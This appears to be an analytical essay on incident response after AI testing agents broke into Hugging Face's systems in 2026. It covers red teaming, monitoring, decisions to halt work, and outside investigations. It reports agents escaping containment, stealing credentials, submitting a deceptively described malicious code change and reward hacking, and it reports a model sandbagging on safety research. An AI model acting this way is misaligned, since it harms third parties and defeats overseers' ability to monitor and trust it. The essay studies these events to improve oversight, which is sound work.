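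*Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026), a proposal from Apollo, comes closer to testing the response. It suggests that evaluators working inside a developer should test six claims about its monitoring. They would check whether anyone would notice an agent subverting a monitor, and whether the developer would disclose the incident appropriately. The first claim is that monitors cover every internal use of the models. OpenAI would not have met this claim in July, because it was not running its reasoning monitors on the hacking tests. The proposal deliberately leaves out containment, so a developer could meet all six claims and still be slow to stop the agents.

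### OpenAI's plan for continuous red teaming

After the break-in, OpenAI announced that it would regularly use its own models to attack its research environments. In August its existing red teams were still doing the first assessments, and OpenAI planned to move toward "continuous agentic red teaming", in which AI agents do more of the work by themselves.

Having agents look for flaws on the company's behalf could be very useful as system red teaming. Agents as capable as those in July might well have found the holes in the package server first. A yearly test by a few people would have been much less likely to find them, especially in a network that engineers keep changing.

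But continuous red teaming may make the responders' job harder. If red-team agents are always attacking the network, almost every alert will have an innocent explanation, as the June alert seemed to. Responders would need a list of red-team actions that they can check quickly, and a rule that they treat any suspicious action as a real attack until they have checked. OpenAI could test responders by sometimes leaving a red-team action off the list and seeing whether anyone stops it.

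### How a red team becomes notional

A red team test with a narrow scope does no harm if everyone remembers its limits, but a company may wrongly take "the testers could not defeat this monitor" to mean "we would catch a hostile agent". In the Millennium Challenge war game, Red was not allowed to attack Blue's forces during the 17 days they took to move into the Gulf, so the game could not test whether Blue would have arrived safely.

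Defenders who know even roughly when an attack is coming can put their best people on duty. Van Riper's team could not start a significant attack between nine at night and nine in the morning, which protected Blue for half of every day. OpenAI's main alerts last summer came on weekends, so a red team that worked only office hours would have missed the times when the company most needed testing.

Red teams also achieve little if nobody has to act on their findings. Van Riper gave six copies of the report to senior leaders at the Joint Forces Command and never received a reply. The journalist Nate Jones requested the report in 2013, and the Pentagon took eleven years to release part of it, according to the National Security Archive (2024).

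OpenAI has done better. It told METR that it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026) points out that METR has not checked the fixes. Each finding should have a named owner and a deadline, and the people who found the weakness should test for it again after the repair.

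The last problem is that the tester may be weaker than the real opponent. The Army's training center in California was valuable partly because its opposing force was better than most visiting units. In Millennium Challenge, the controllers' staff assumed that once Blue had destroyed Red's main communications, Red would switch to cell phones and satellite links, which Blue could intercept. Van Riper had prepared to use couriers instead. The controllers had expected Red to act as they would themselves, and AI developers could easily make the same mistake about a model.

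### Whether people or AI systems can play the agents

A human tester is a poor substitute for many agents. Someone working 40 hours a week works 120 hours in three weeks. The roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged messages in July would have matched that total in six minutes if they had all run at once.

The number of attempts matters most when success is rare. Suppose, for illustration, that each attempt to get through a defense has an independent 0.5% chance of working. A person who makes 50 attempts will find nothing about 78% of the time and may conclude that the defense is sound. If 1,200 agents make one attempt each, at least one will get through more than 99% of the time. The July agents' attempts were not independent because they shared what they learned, which probably made them more effective.

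People are still better at some parts of the role, though this advantage may not last long. METR (2026) noted in a June progress report that agents did much worse at tasks requiring strategic judgment, stealth or an understanding of an adversary than at engineering work whose results are easy to check. A human tester can think about which warning a tired responder would dismiss. The July agents rarely thought about human investigators, so a person may better simulate the more dangerous agents that could come later.

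AI testers can supply the numbers, but they have drawbacks. Developers often build their monitors from their own models, and a red team built from the same models may overlook the same things. An AI tester that doesn't try its hardest will make the defenses look stronger than they are, and the developer may not realize it. AI testers can also cause an incident, as the July agents did.

The most promising arrangement combines the two. A developer could have someone who knows how the company works direct many agents in a sealed copy of its research network, and send the resulting alerts to whoever is actually on call. The responders would have to recognize and stop a large group of agents with their usual tools, while somebody outside the exercise stood ready to end it. Nobody seems to have published a test like this. Its main weakness would be that engineers might leave out of the copy a shared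 service that seems unimportant, like the one the agents escaped through in July.

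## Who may halt the work, and whether they will

Plans, drills and red teams can help people recognize trouble, but they are less useful if the people in charge recognize it and carry on. On this view, AI developers lack the willingness to stop urgent or profitable work, and OpenAI's staff let the test of 27 June continue because nobody wanted to hear that it had to stop.

### The right to stop and the reasons not to

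A company can settle who has the right to order a halt with a sentence in its response plan. But staff learn their incentives by watching how managers treat colleagues, including those who order a halt and turn out to be wrong.

Anyone aboard the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig had the authority to stop a job that looked unsafe, but nobody stopped the work that led to the blowout and explosion in April 2010. The New York Times later reported that in a survey a few weeks before the explosion, only about half of the workers interviewed felt they could report a risky situation without reprisal.

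OpenAI's on-call staff may not have had the authority to stop the test. The company's technical report says they "advised" that the test did not have to stop, which suggests the final decision may have been someone else's. OpenAI has not said whose it was, or how it treats an employee who stops an expensive run over a false alarm.

### How warnings become normal

People can also fail to stop because they no longer see a warning as a warning. *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, is the best-known account of how this happens.

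The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a booster rocket joint that rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. The joint was designed on the assumption that gas would not damage the rings, but engineers found damage after the second shuttle flight, in 1981. They studied it, concluded that the rings still had a margin of safety, and noted that each joint had a second ring as a backup. More shuttles returned safely with damaged rings, and by 1985 the engineers treated a certain amount of damage as expected.

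In what Vaughan calls the normalization of deviance, people repeatedly see departures from their original standard, no disaster follows, and they come to regard the departures as acceptable. Each decision relies on the one before, so nobody has to approve the whole change from the original standard to the current one.

The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended waiting because very cold weather was forecast and they feared that cold rings would seal too slowly. NASA managers challenged their evidence, and Thiokol's managers then overruled the engineers. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, later testified that they had to prove the launch was unsafe, although NASA normally required proof that a launch was safe.

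NASA stopped readily for dangers that its rules recognized, as it had the day before, when it postponed the same launch because of crosswinds. Vaughan argues that the managers mostly followed the rules of an organization that had already accepted the damage, and that they did not knowingly gamble with the crew's lives.

The engineers' skill with data also mattered, because a better chart might have stopped the launch. They had compared temperatures only among the flights with damaged rings, which hid most of the pattern. Across all flights, every launch with a joint colder than 65°F had damaged a ring, while most warmer launches had not.

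OpenAI's warnings also grew more serious between May and early July without any visible disaster. But normalization requires people who remember the earlier warnings, and OpenAI's security leaders apparently did not know about the message board, so ignorance explains their decisions at least as well as normalization does.

Familiarity with cheating may have played a larger part. OpenAI's report calls reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its developers wanted, "a common problem in training and evaluations". Staff who often see models cheat could easily assume that another case is routine. A clearer example of normalization is that the UK AI Security Institute was slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved.

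### Older predictions about stopping

Redwood Research's *Catching AIs red-handed* considers what a developer should do after catching a model trying to escape or do something else that is hard to reverse. The simplest answer is to stop using the model. Redwood, whose researchers later helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, thought developers might adopt this policy. But it predicted that many people with a stake in the model would strongly oppose stopping when the time came. Customers' contracts, for example, might penalize the developer whenever the model was unavailable. Redwood therefore wanted developers to commit to stopping in advance and to write an exception for such shutdowns into those contracts.

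Redwood had in mind a model that deliberately works against its developer's safety measures. The July agents were trying to pass a test, so OpenAI's staff had weaker grounds for a permanent shutdown than a developer would have in Redwood's scenario. The staff also had less reason to expect protests from customers, because the internal prototype had no customers.

More broadly, careful development may be hard for any organization to sustain. Safety procedures slow work down, and employees who think the danger is small look for ways around them. During a long halt, managers have to find other work for whole teams, and researchers who disagree with the decision can leave for a rival. If so, a developer should find it much easier to stop one test for an afternoon than to hold back an important model for months.

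Both predictions are easy to confirm after the fact, since somebody always objects to an expensive decision. A fairer test is whether developers stopped despite the objections, and how much they lost by stopping.

### Release pressure and the Preparedness team

OpenAI staff have told WIRED that pressure to release models crowded out safety work. This agrees with what two employees told The New York Times about emails they sent executives before the break-in. The emails are the stronger evidence because the employees wrote them before anyone knew what would happen that summer, and because staff who speak to reporters after a scandal are more likely than their colleagues to be unhappy.

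None of this shows that pressure caused a particular decision. The hacking tests restarted on 7 July, two days before OpenAI made GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models being tested, widely available. Kahn and Forlini report that the government had asked the company to hold back the model's initial release, so it was already late. The timing suggests that pressure may have played a part, but OpenAI has published nothing linking the two events, and engineers might have restarted the tests simply because the server was working again.

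It is also unclear whether OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, weeks after the break-in, to streamline the company before going public. OpenAI denied this the next day and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

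Nobody disputes that senior staff in existing teams now handle separate risks, and nobody appears to have lost a job. The disagreement is largely about whether this still counts as a Preparedness team.

Incident response depends largely on who can put the warning signs together and order a halt. Dividing the work looks unwise after a break-in that several groups at OpenAI had each partly foreseen. On the other hand, one head of safety with clear authority might act faster than a separate team that could only make recommendations. OpenAI's risk assessments continued after the reported breakup, and about a week later they led the company to slow down its next major model.

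### What developers stopped in 2026

That model was Astra. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level of danger in its Preparedness Framework. For hacking, this roughly means that a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI paused any work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face break-in.

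| Developer and date | What stopped | What prompted it | How long |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, June | Mythos and Fable, for all users and staff | US export controls | About two weeks |
| OpenAI, July | All training and use of the prototype and its derivatives | The break-in | No announced restart |
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | The break-in | Two weeks |
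| OpenAI, summer | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | The break-in and the evidence about Astra | Until 28 August |
| OpenAI, August | Parts of Astra's development, and its release | Astra's hacking ability | At least until September for the release |
| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models | Its own models' intrusions | Several weeks, with some still paused in September |

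Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards for doing them well.

This record is better than a strong version of the willingness theory would predict, though some of the halts are stronger evidence than others. OpenAI gave up little by shutting down the prototype, because only a small number of employees used it and it was never meant for release. OpenAI kept selling GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part in the break-in.

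OpenAI has a reasonable defense. It disabled many safeguards for the tests, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that, judging by later testing, the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incident. In a trap modeled on the break-in, also described there, GPT-5.6 Sol without those safeguards tried to attack the surrounding security systems in 56% of the trials, while Astra never did. The decision to keep selling GPT-5.6 Sol therefore depends heavily on safeguards that OpenAI itself tested after the incident.

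The Astra delay is stronger evidence because OpenAI wanted to sell the model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that this may have been the first time a leading developer slowed one of its own models over hacking risks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no figure.

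OpenAI was also keeping a promise, at least in part. Its framework says that when a model reaches the Critical level, the company will "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards, but OpenAI paused only the work that fell short of its new rules. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller training runs and evaluations continued. By 1 September the company had concluded that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release. This reading of the promise is defensible, since the framework allows work to resume once the safeguards exist, but OpenAI itself wrote the promise, interpreted it and judged whether it had kept it.

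Several outside experts argued that the promise should have applied sooner because the models behind the break-in looked Critical, according to *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already crossed its own red lines* (Nolan, 2026). Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, agreed but acknowledged that the wording left room for dispute, because the threshold refers to flaws "of all severity levels". OpenAI did not answer Fortune's question about which level applied. It stopped the prototype on the day the article appeared, but did not concede that the framework required it.

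A commitment made in advance is meant to prevent arguments during an emergency, but if its trigger is vague, people will argue about whether the trigger applies. OpenAI had already faced such a dispute in February, when critics said it had skipped safeguards that its framework required for GPT-5.3-Codex. The company replied that the safeguards were necessary only for models that could also work independently for long periods.

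Anthropic's case suggests that a formal promise to pause may matter less than one would expect. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, but that summer it paused some training. It also stopped outside hacking tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its own tests. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) counts Anthropic as the second leading developer to reveal such a pause.

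These voluntary halts all came after the break-in had become public, or after a company had found similar intrusions of its own. By then, journalists, customers and state attorneys general were watching, and a developer that carried on as usual would have suffered for it. An engineer looking at an ambiguous alert when no one outside is watching has almost the opposite incentives. The summer's halts show that developers can bear a large cost once everyone agrees there is a problem, but they are weak evidence of what staff will do before then.

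According to Kahn and Forlini, Anthropic had to disable its Mythos and Fable models for everyone in June, including its own employees, because the government imposed export controls on them. The government acted after Amazon found a way around Fable's safeguards against hacking. It lifted the controls after two weeks, once Anthropic had strengthened the safeguards and agreed to help build a common scale for grading such weaknesses.

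This halt shows that a leading developer can switch off important products worldwide and bring them back. A developer that calls such a step impossible will now be harder to believe, although a company with less money might not have survived the same order as easily. Because Anthropic did not choose the halt, it is not evidence of whether the company would stop willingly.

### Deciding whom to tell

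People may also be reluctant to make decisions other than stopping a system, such as alerting the police. In February 2026 an attacker killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account about eight months earlier, after its systems flagged conversations about gun violence. The Wall Street Journal reported that employees had debated whether to alert the police and some had urged the company's leaders to do so. The leaders decided that the account did not meet their standard of a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm. OpenAI contacted the police after the attack.

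This was misuse by a customer, not a system escaping control, but it makes a failure of decision rights unusually easy to tell apart from other failures. The company noticed the danger, cut off the account, and passed the question to people with the authority to answer it, who answered no. Clearer decision rights would not have changed that answer, because the problem was the standard the leaders applied.

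OpenAI had a reason for the standard. It has hundreds of millions of users, many of whom write about violence for fiction, out of anger or in distress. Reporting them all would send police to the homes of many harmless people and might discourage others from seeking help. We also do not know how many similar accounts OpenAI had banned without any violence following. Still, the company later told the Canadian government that it would have referred the account to the police under its revised rules, so it no longer defends its earlier threshold.

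The case also shows why a developer's standard of proof should depend on how much harm a mistaken response would do. Calling the police should require more certainty than pausing an internal test, because a mistaken call can seriously harm an innocent person, while a mistaken pause wastes some computer time.

### When a pause is worth its cost

Developers can reply that false alarms are common, halts are expensive, and rivals will keep working in the meantime. Each point has some truth. OpenAI warns that Astra's monitors may sometimes stop legitimate work, and estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it watches.

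Whether a pause is worthwhile depends on four quantities: the chance that the alert is real (*p*), the harm a real incident would cause (*H*), the share of that harm a pause would prevent (*r*), and the cost of pausing (*C*). Pausing is worth its cost when

*p* × *r* × *H* > *C*

so the break-even chance is *C* divided by *r* × *H*. Suppose a pause prevents half the harm. The table compares a two-hour pause of one test, costing $20,000, with a two-week halt to major training, costing $100 million. All the amounts are invented.

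| Harm from a real incident | Break-even chance for the two-hour pause | Break-even chance for the two-week halt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $50 million | 0.08%, or 1 in 1,250 | Never worth it |
| $10 billion | 0.0004%, or 1 in 250,000 | 2% |

The developers' reply is weak for short pauses. Even with the smaller harm, staff should pause the test when 1,249 of every 1,250 alerts are false. If OpenAI's responders on 27 June had put the chance of a serious incident at only 5%, these figures would have justified spending up to $1.25 million on a pause. Stopping one test for a weekend would probably have cost less.

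The reply is stronger when alerts are frequent. A team that paused for ten false alarms a day, at $20,000 each, would spend $73 million a year. If each real incident would cause $50 million of harm, the pauses would have to prevent about three every two years to pay for themselves. A company with this many false alarms should make its monitors more accurate and its pauses cheaper, for example by letting staff freeze a test and later resume it where it stopped. It should not encourage staff to ignore alerts.

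The reply is strongest against long halts. A two-week stop is hard to justify on one ambiguous alert unless the possible harm is enormous. Rivals could also use the two weeks to catch up, while a two-hour pause would gain them almost nothing. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* describes an open letter in which more than 1,000 employees of leading developers, including the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing automated AI development. Their request suggests they did not expect companies to hold back for long on their own.

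The calculation so far counts harm to everyone, but a developer bears only part of it. Hugging Face, for instance, had to rebuild machines and replace credentials because of someone else's test. If a developer expects to bear a fifth of the harm, its break-even chance for the two-hour pause rises from 1 in 1,250 to 1 in 250. It would have a financial reason to ignore alerts whose chance falls between those two levels, even though pausing would be better for the public. Legal liability could narrow this gap.

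The person on call may face an even larger gap, because everyone notices when an employee interrupts a colleague's test, but a missed warning may never be discovered. So it makes sense to let the person on call order a short pause alone, and to reserve long halts for executives who can weigh the larger consequences. But this will work only if managers judge each pause by what the employee knew at the time. At a break-even chance of 1 in 1,250, nearly every pause that staff are right to order will turn out to have been unnecessary, so staff who are judged by results will soon learn not to order any.

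## Whether a poor first response can be repaired

Whatever rules a developer adopts, its staff will sometimes miss a warning or choose not to act on it. Premise 5 is that a poor first response may be impossible to repair. If the premise is wrong, expensive preparation makes less sense, because a developer could handle its first serious incident badly, learn from it and do better next time.

### Armies that lost first and won later

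American military history gives some reason to think a poor first response can be repaired. *Seeds of Victory* (Ellman, 2025) pairs eight American defeats between 1776 and 1950 with later victories. In Ellman's account, leaders such as George Washington, Chester Nimitz and Matthew Ridgway worked out why they had lost, changed their training, tactics and strategy, and won. The time from defeat to victory ranged from about three months, in Korea, to about fourteen, between Bull Run and Antietam. The Navy won at Midway six months after Pearl Harbor.

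Ellman chose defeats that led to victories, so the book can't show how often armies recover. Winning is also weak evidence that an army has learned. Ellman counts Buna as the recovery from the loss of Luzon, in the Philippines, but Heller and Stofft's collection includes it as a first battle with heavy losses. The Army won there despite making many beginners' mistakes.

Ellman extends the argument to Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where American forces often recovered on the battlefield but eventually withdrew. Units can apparently learn a lot during a war even if the overall effort doesn't succeed.

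*On Flexibility* (Finkel, 2011) examines what allows an army to recover from a surprise. Finkel, an Israeli colonel who worked on doctrine, thinks armies should put less effort into predicting the next battlefield and more into being able to recover quickly. Their predictions are usually wrong, and Finkel argues that relying on them has made surprise more likely.

*On Flexibility* compares four recoveries with three failures, according to a review by Raphael Marcus (2014). Including failures makes it a better test than Ellman's, though seven cases are very few. In 1973 Egyptian anti-tank weapons surprised Israeli tank crews in the Sinai. Israeli commanders were used to improvising, and they changed their tactics during a war that lasted less than three weeks. Soviet forces in Afghanistan had years to adapt but never recovered from the surprise of finding themselves ineffective. Marcus blames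 rigid doctrine and a hierarchy that left soldiers little freedom to act.

Finkel also grades an army's recovery from surprise on four levels. In a complete recovery, the army overcomes the surprise and finds a counter of its own. At the second level it neutralizes the damage, at the third it only reduces it, and at the fourth it fails to reduce it. On this scale, OpenAI's first repair in July was close to a failure, because the agents soon got around it. Its response after 20 July was much better and mostly neutralized the damage. Nobody will know whether the recovery was complete until another group of agents tries something similar.

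### Resilience and foresight

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made a more general case for recovery in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He contrasted anticipation, which means predicting and preventing dangers, with resilience, the ability to cope with dangers once they appear and learn from them. Anticipation works when people can predict a danger well. When they can't, they may spend heavily on guarding against the wrong thing and miss the small failures that would have taught them something.

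This argument applies best to AI if the technology spreads slowly, as electricity did. Companies would then trust AI systems with important work only after the systems had done well at less important work, and most bad designs would fail early, while the harm was small. Forecasts of an AI catastrophe are also poorly supported, because there are no past catastrophes to count and no reliable model to base estimates on. Defenses that help with many kinds of trouble, such as secure infrastructure and incident reporting, might therefore be a better use of money than defenses against one imagined disaster.

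The Hugging Face break-in supports part of this. OpenAI had not predicted the message board, and Hugging Face coped fairly well with a kind of attacker it had never faced. But the agents did their damage during a test, not in a job anyone had trusted them with, so caution about deployment did not stop them.

Resilience also needs preparation. A tool for halting tests, a staffed contact point and a well-practiced on-call team all help with surprises, but a developer must have them in place beforehand. Even someone who agrees with Wildavsky therefore has good reason to hold the Saturday drill.

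Learning from failures works only if the organization survives them. Suppose a developer needs five serious incidents to become good at handling them. If each has a 1% chance of doing irreversible harm, the developer has about a 95% chance of avoiding such harm in all five. If the risk instead doubles with each incident because the systems are becoming more capable, from 1% for the first to 16% for the fifth, the developer's chance of avoiding such harm falls to about 72%. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why trial and error becomes a worse strategy as the systems improve.

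### When the first failure may be the last

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think that the decisive failure will offer no second chance. In *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), they argue that a hostile superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, would not make a clumsy mistake that left people time to shut it down. They conclude that any disaster people survive will come from a weaker system, and that people may learn the wrong lesson from it. For example, if terrorists used AI to make a biological weapon, developers might argue that they had to build better AI quickly to defend against the next one.

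They also expect the warnings to be ambiguous. Each attempt by an AI to escape will be only a little more serious than the last, so people will treat it as nothing new. Vaughan described the same process at NASA.

They also argue that AI failures are harder to diagnose than spacecraft failures. After a fire killed the three Apollo 1 astronauts in 1967, NASA's engineers understood the spacecraft well enough to trace the probable causes, including worn wiring near a leaky cooling line and a cabin full of pure oxygen. They fixed the design, and six of the seven later attempts to land on the moon succeeded. AI developers can't trace bad behavior to a specific fault in the model. Instead, they retrain it until the behavior becomes rare, which does not always remove the behavior.

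The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Anthropic's newer models still sometimes did serious harm in the company's imitation of the package case, as Yudkowsky and Soares would expect. Astra passed OpenAI's imitation of the break-in, which is encouraging, but a test based on the last incident does not reliably predict how a model will behave in a different one.

Yudkowsky and Soares wrote in August 2025 that people had met earlier warnings with "a collective shrug". The response to the break-in was stronger. Developers paused valuable work, and members of Congress introduced two AI safety bills two days after OpenAI's admission. It is less clear whether people drew the right lesson. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the COVID-19 pandemic did not lead to a ban on research that makes viruses more dangerous, even though experts could not rule out a lab leak. They also think the United States invaded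 Iraq after the attacks of 11 September 2001 partly because some officials already wanted to. If people respond to a shock with plans they already have, the response depends heavily on which plans exist beforehand.

The claim about superintelligence is hard to test, because no incident that people survive can refute it. It also doesn't show that the next serious incident will be the last. But a system could do irreversible harm without being unbeatable. Premise 5 is false for the July break-in, because both companies recovered. It becomes more plausible as systems become more capable, though nobody knows how many serious incidents will come before an unsurvivable one.

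### What recovery requires

The military cases suggest that an organization needs four things to recover: losses it can survive, time before the next fight, a true account of what went wrong, and somebody with the authority to change things.

The losses in July were small and repairable, but some losses would be permanent. If someone stole a copy of a model's weights, for example, the developer couldn't take it back.

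Time is a bigger problem. Even the fastest of Ellman's recoveries took about three months. By 1 September, six weeks after it discovered its part in the break-in, OpenAI had judged Astra's safeguards good enough for release. A more capable model poses some new problems, so lessons from the old one may go out of date before anyone has applied them. But a developer can gain time by pausing its own work, as OpenAI and Anthropic did last summer, an option France did not have in 1940.

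Authority should be the easiest of the four to repair. The Army replaced Fredendall with George Patton within two weeks of the German withdrawal from Kasserine. An AI developer's leaders can act as quickly, and the summer's halts showed that they sometimes do. But they can't correct a decision without an accurate account of it.

### The investigation by METR and Redwood Research

OpenAI deserves credit for letting outsiders investigate while its own inquiry was still under way. Wijk and colleagues reached an agreement with the company on 29 July. They planned to spend two days there, but OpenAI invited them back twice in August, for a total of six days. They took no payment, though they used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

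The agreement limited the investigators to seven questions about the agents, one of which OpenAI added, and to the period from 26 June to 13 July. This excluded the message boards of May and the takeover of OpenAI's systems on 19 July. Almost everything the investigators read dated from 7 July or later.

On the first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. They received a much fuller set only on the third visit, and then learned that a name they had taken for a project stage belonged to an agent. According to a summary by Wijk and colleagues, this agent had orchestrated a significant fraction of the cheating research. If the investigation had ended after two days, the investigators would have misunderstood one of the main participants.

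In late July, METR had described what a full investigation would need, in a proposal that The Decoder summarized. At OpenAI, the investigators got much less than METR had proposed.

| What METR wanted for a full investigation | What the investigators had |
| --- | --- |
| The ability to run every model involved | No access to the prototype, which made up about 95% of the agents |
| Complete transcripts | Most of the relevant activity from 7 to 13 July, with the fuller set arriving on the last visit |
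| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None, since the origins of the behavior in training were out of scope |
| Weeks or months | Six days |

The missing prototype is probably the most serious gap. OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted the model and that its own researchers could not use it either. This was cautious, since the model had just attacked another company. But Anthropic revised its first account partly because researchers re-ran the models involved and saw them misbehave again. Nobody could check OpenAI's account in the same way without the prototype.

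The GPT-5.6 Sol agents that did most of the analysis produced well over a thousand pages, and the investigators took a while to find some of their mistakes. One agent left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

The analysis was also sometimes too charitable. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a harmless-sounding description. The agent that analyzed this did not make clear that the proposal was deceptive. When the investigators had a second agent check the analysis, it suggested that the first agent might have been too harsh, because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

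OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from its general scope and terms. It let the investigators quote 30 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, while their private report had more than 100. They say OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. They also admit that worry about discouraging other developers from inviting investigators influenced some of their judgments while drafting and negotiating redactions, but they stand by their findings. US air-crash investigators have less need to worry about this, because they can demand evidence and don't depend on an airline's invitation.

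The result is a good account of what the agents did in one week, but the investigators did not check OpenAI's own report on how its staff responded.

Relying on AI for such investigations may also become riskier. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that Astra had done worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. On matched coding tasks, Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI described the work as safety research and about 16% when OpenAI described it as capabilities research. GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost no difference, which is mildly reassuring about the August investigation. But investigators of the next incident will probably want to use the most capable model available, and will have to check whether it is performing at its full ability.

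### Evaluators inside the companies

Since the break-in, outside evaluators have begun working inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. This could make it easier to get a true account of a future incident, because evaluators who are already there don't have to wait to be invited.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun to receive "employee-like access". The team's six members use company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require them to remove some sensitive information but can't veto their conclusions. Anthropic was also in early talks with Hugging Face about having it become an evaluator, which would let a company that was recently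 a victim see inside a developer.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared evaluators such as METR to the supervisors that governments place in banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that the comparison fails because Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time, while a bank can't remove its supervisors. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff and is too close to the industry, and quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. These are good reasons not to treat METR as a regulator, but its reports may still be useful, since a team with no power to give orders can still publish findings that embarrass a company.

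Funding raises a similar question about Accenture, a consulting firm that will also evaluate Anthropic's models. Anthropic is paying for the work but thinks pooled or government funding would be better, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026). Anthropic also concedes in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards exist yet for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it.

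OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four organizations:

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models work secretly against the company and whether anyone would notice.
- Transluce, which studies the behavior of AI systems, has six weeks to review how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
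- METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that the company's tests and monitors may have missed.
- Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that, according to critics, OpenAI had not provided the "employee-like access" its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organizations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist for this kind of work, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more people.

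These restrictions matter because some of OpenAI's staff knew about the message board before the break-in, but the leaders in charge did not. An outsider might have made the connection by reading internal messages and talking freely to staff, but would be less likely to with access only to selected data and approved employees.

Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. But if OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. This term is especially useful because readers would at least know where the gaps are. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the program falls short of Altman's promise but is still welcome, because nobody forced OpenAI to start it.

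None of the four seems to be responsible for testing how OpenAI's staff respond to an alarm. METR's work on the training run comes closest to finding an incident that the company has missed, but finding an incident is separate from responding to it.

### Official inquiries

Governments can demand evidence that a company would rather not volunteer. Alabama has subpoenaed OpenAI, and the US Federal Trade Commission confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed both OpenAI and Anthropic. CBS News reported that the commission wanted documents on safety incidents, among other things. The commission is looking for possible violations of consumer protection law, so it may learn more about what the companies told their customers than about why an on-call team let a test continue.

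The two bills introduced on 23 July, which Buie-Moltz describes in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance*, would go further. The AI Kill Switch Act deals with containment. It would require developers of certain powerful systems to keep the ability to slow or shut them down, and would give federal officials emergency powers to intervene. The FRONTIER Act would require independent audits and incident reports to help establish a true account of what happened.

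Inquiries can also make companies less open. Timothy Laseter, who teaches operations at the University of Virginia, told Buie-Moltz that the worst outcome would be for companies to hide problems because they feared punishment or a forced shutdown. The risk is real, since OpenAI itself disclosed some of the most damaging facts about the break-in. Laseter's colleague Chris Parker suggests following the model of product recalls, where companies have reasons to report defects themselves and face consequences if they don't correct them. For AI, that might mean treating a developer much more gently when it promptly reports an incident than when somebody else discovers it. Neither approach helps with an incident that the developer hasn't noticed.

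### The record since August

No developer seems to have disclosed another break-in on the scale of July's between September and early December 2026. The new controls may be working, but three months without such a disclosure are weak evidence of that, because Anthropic took about seven months to discover its January 2026 intrusion.

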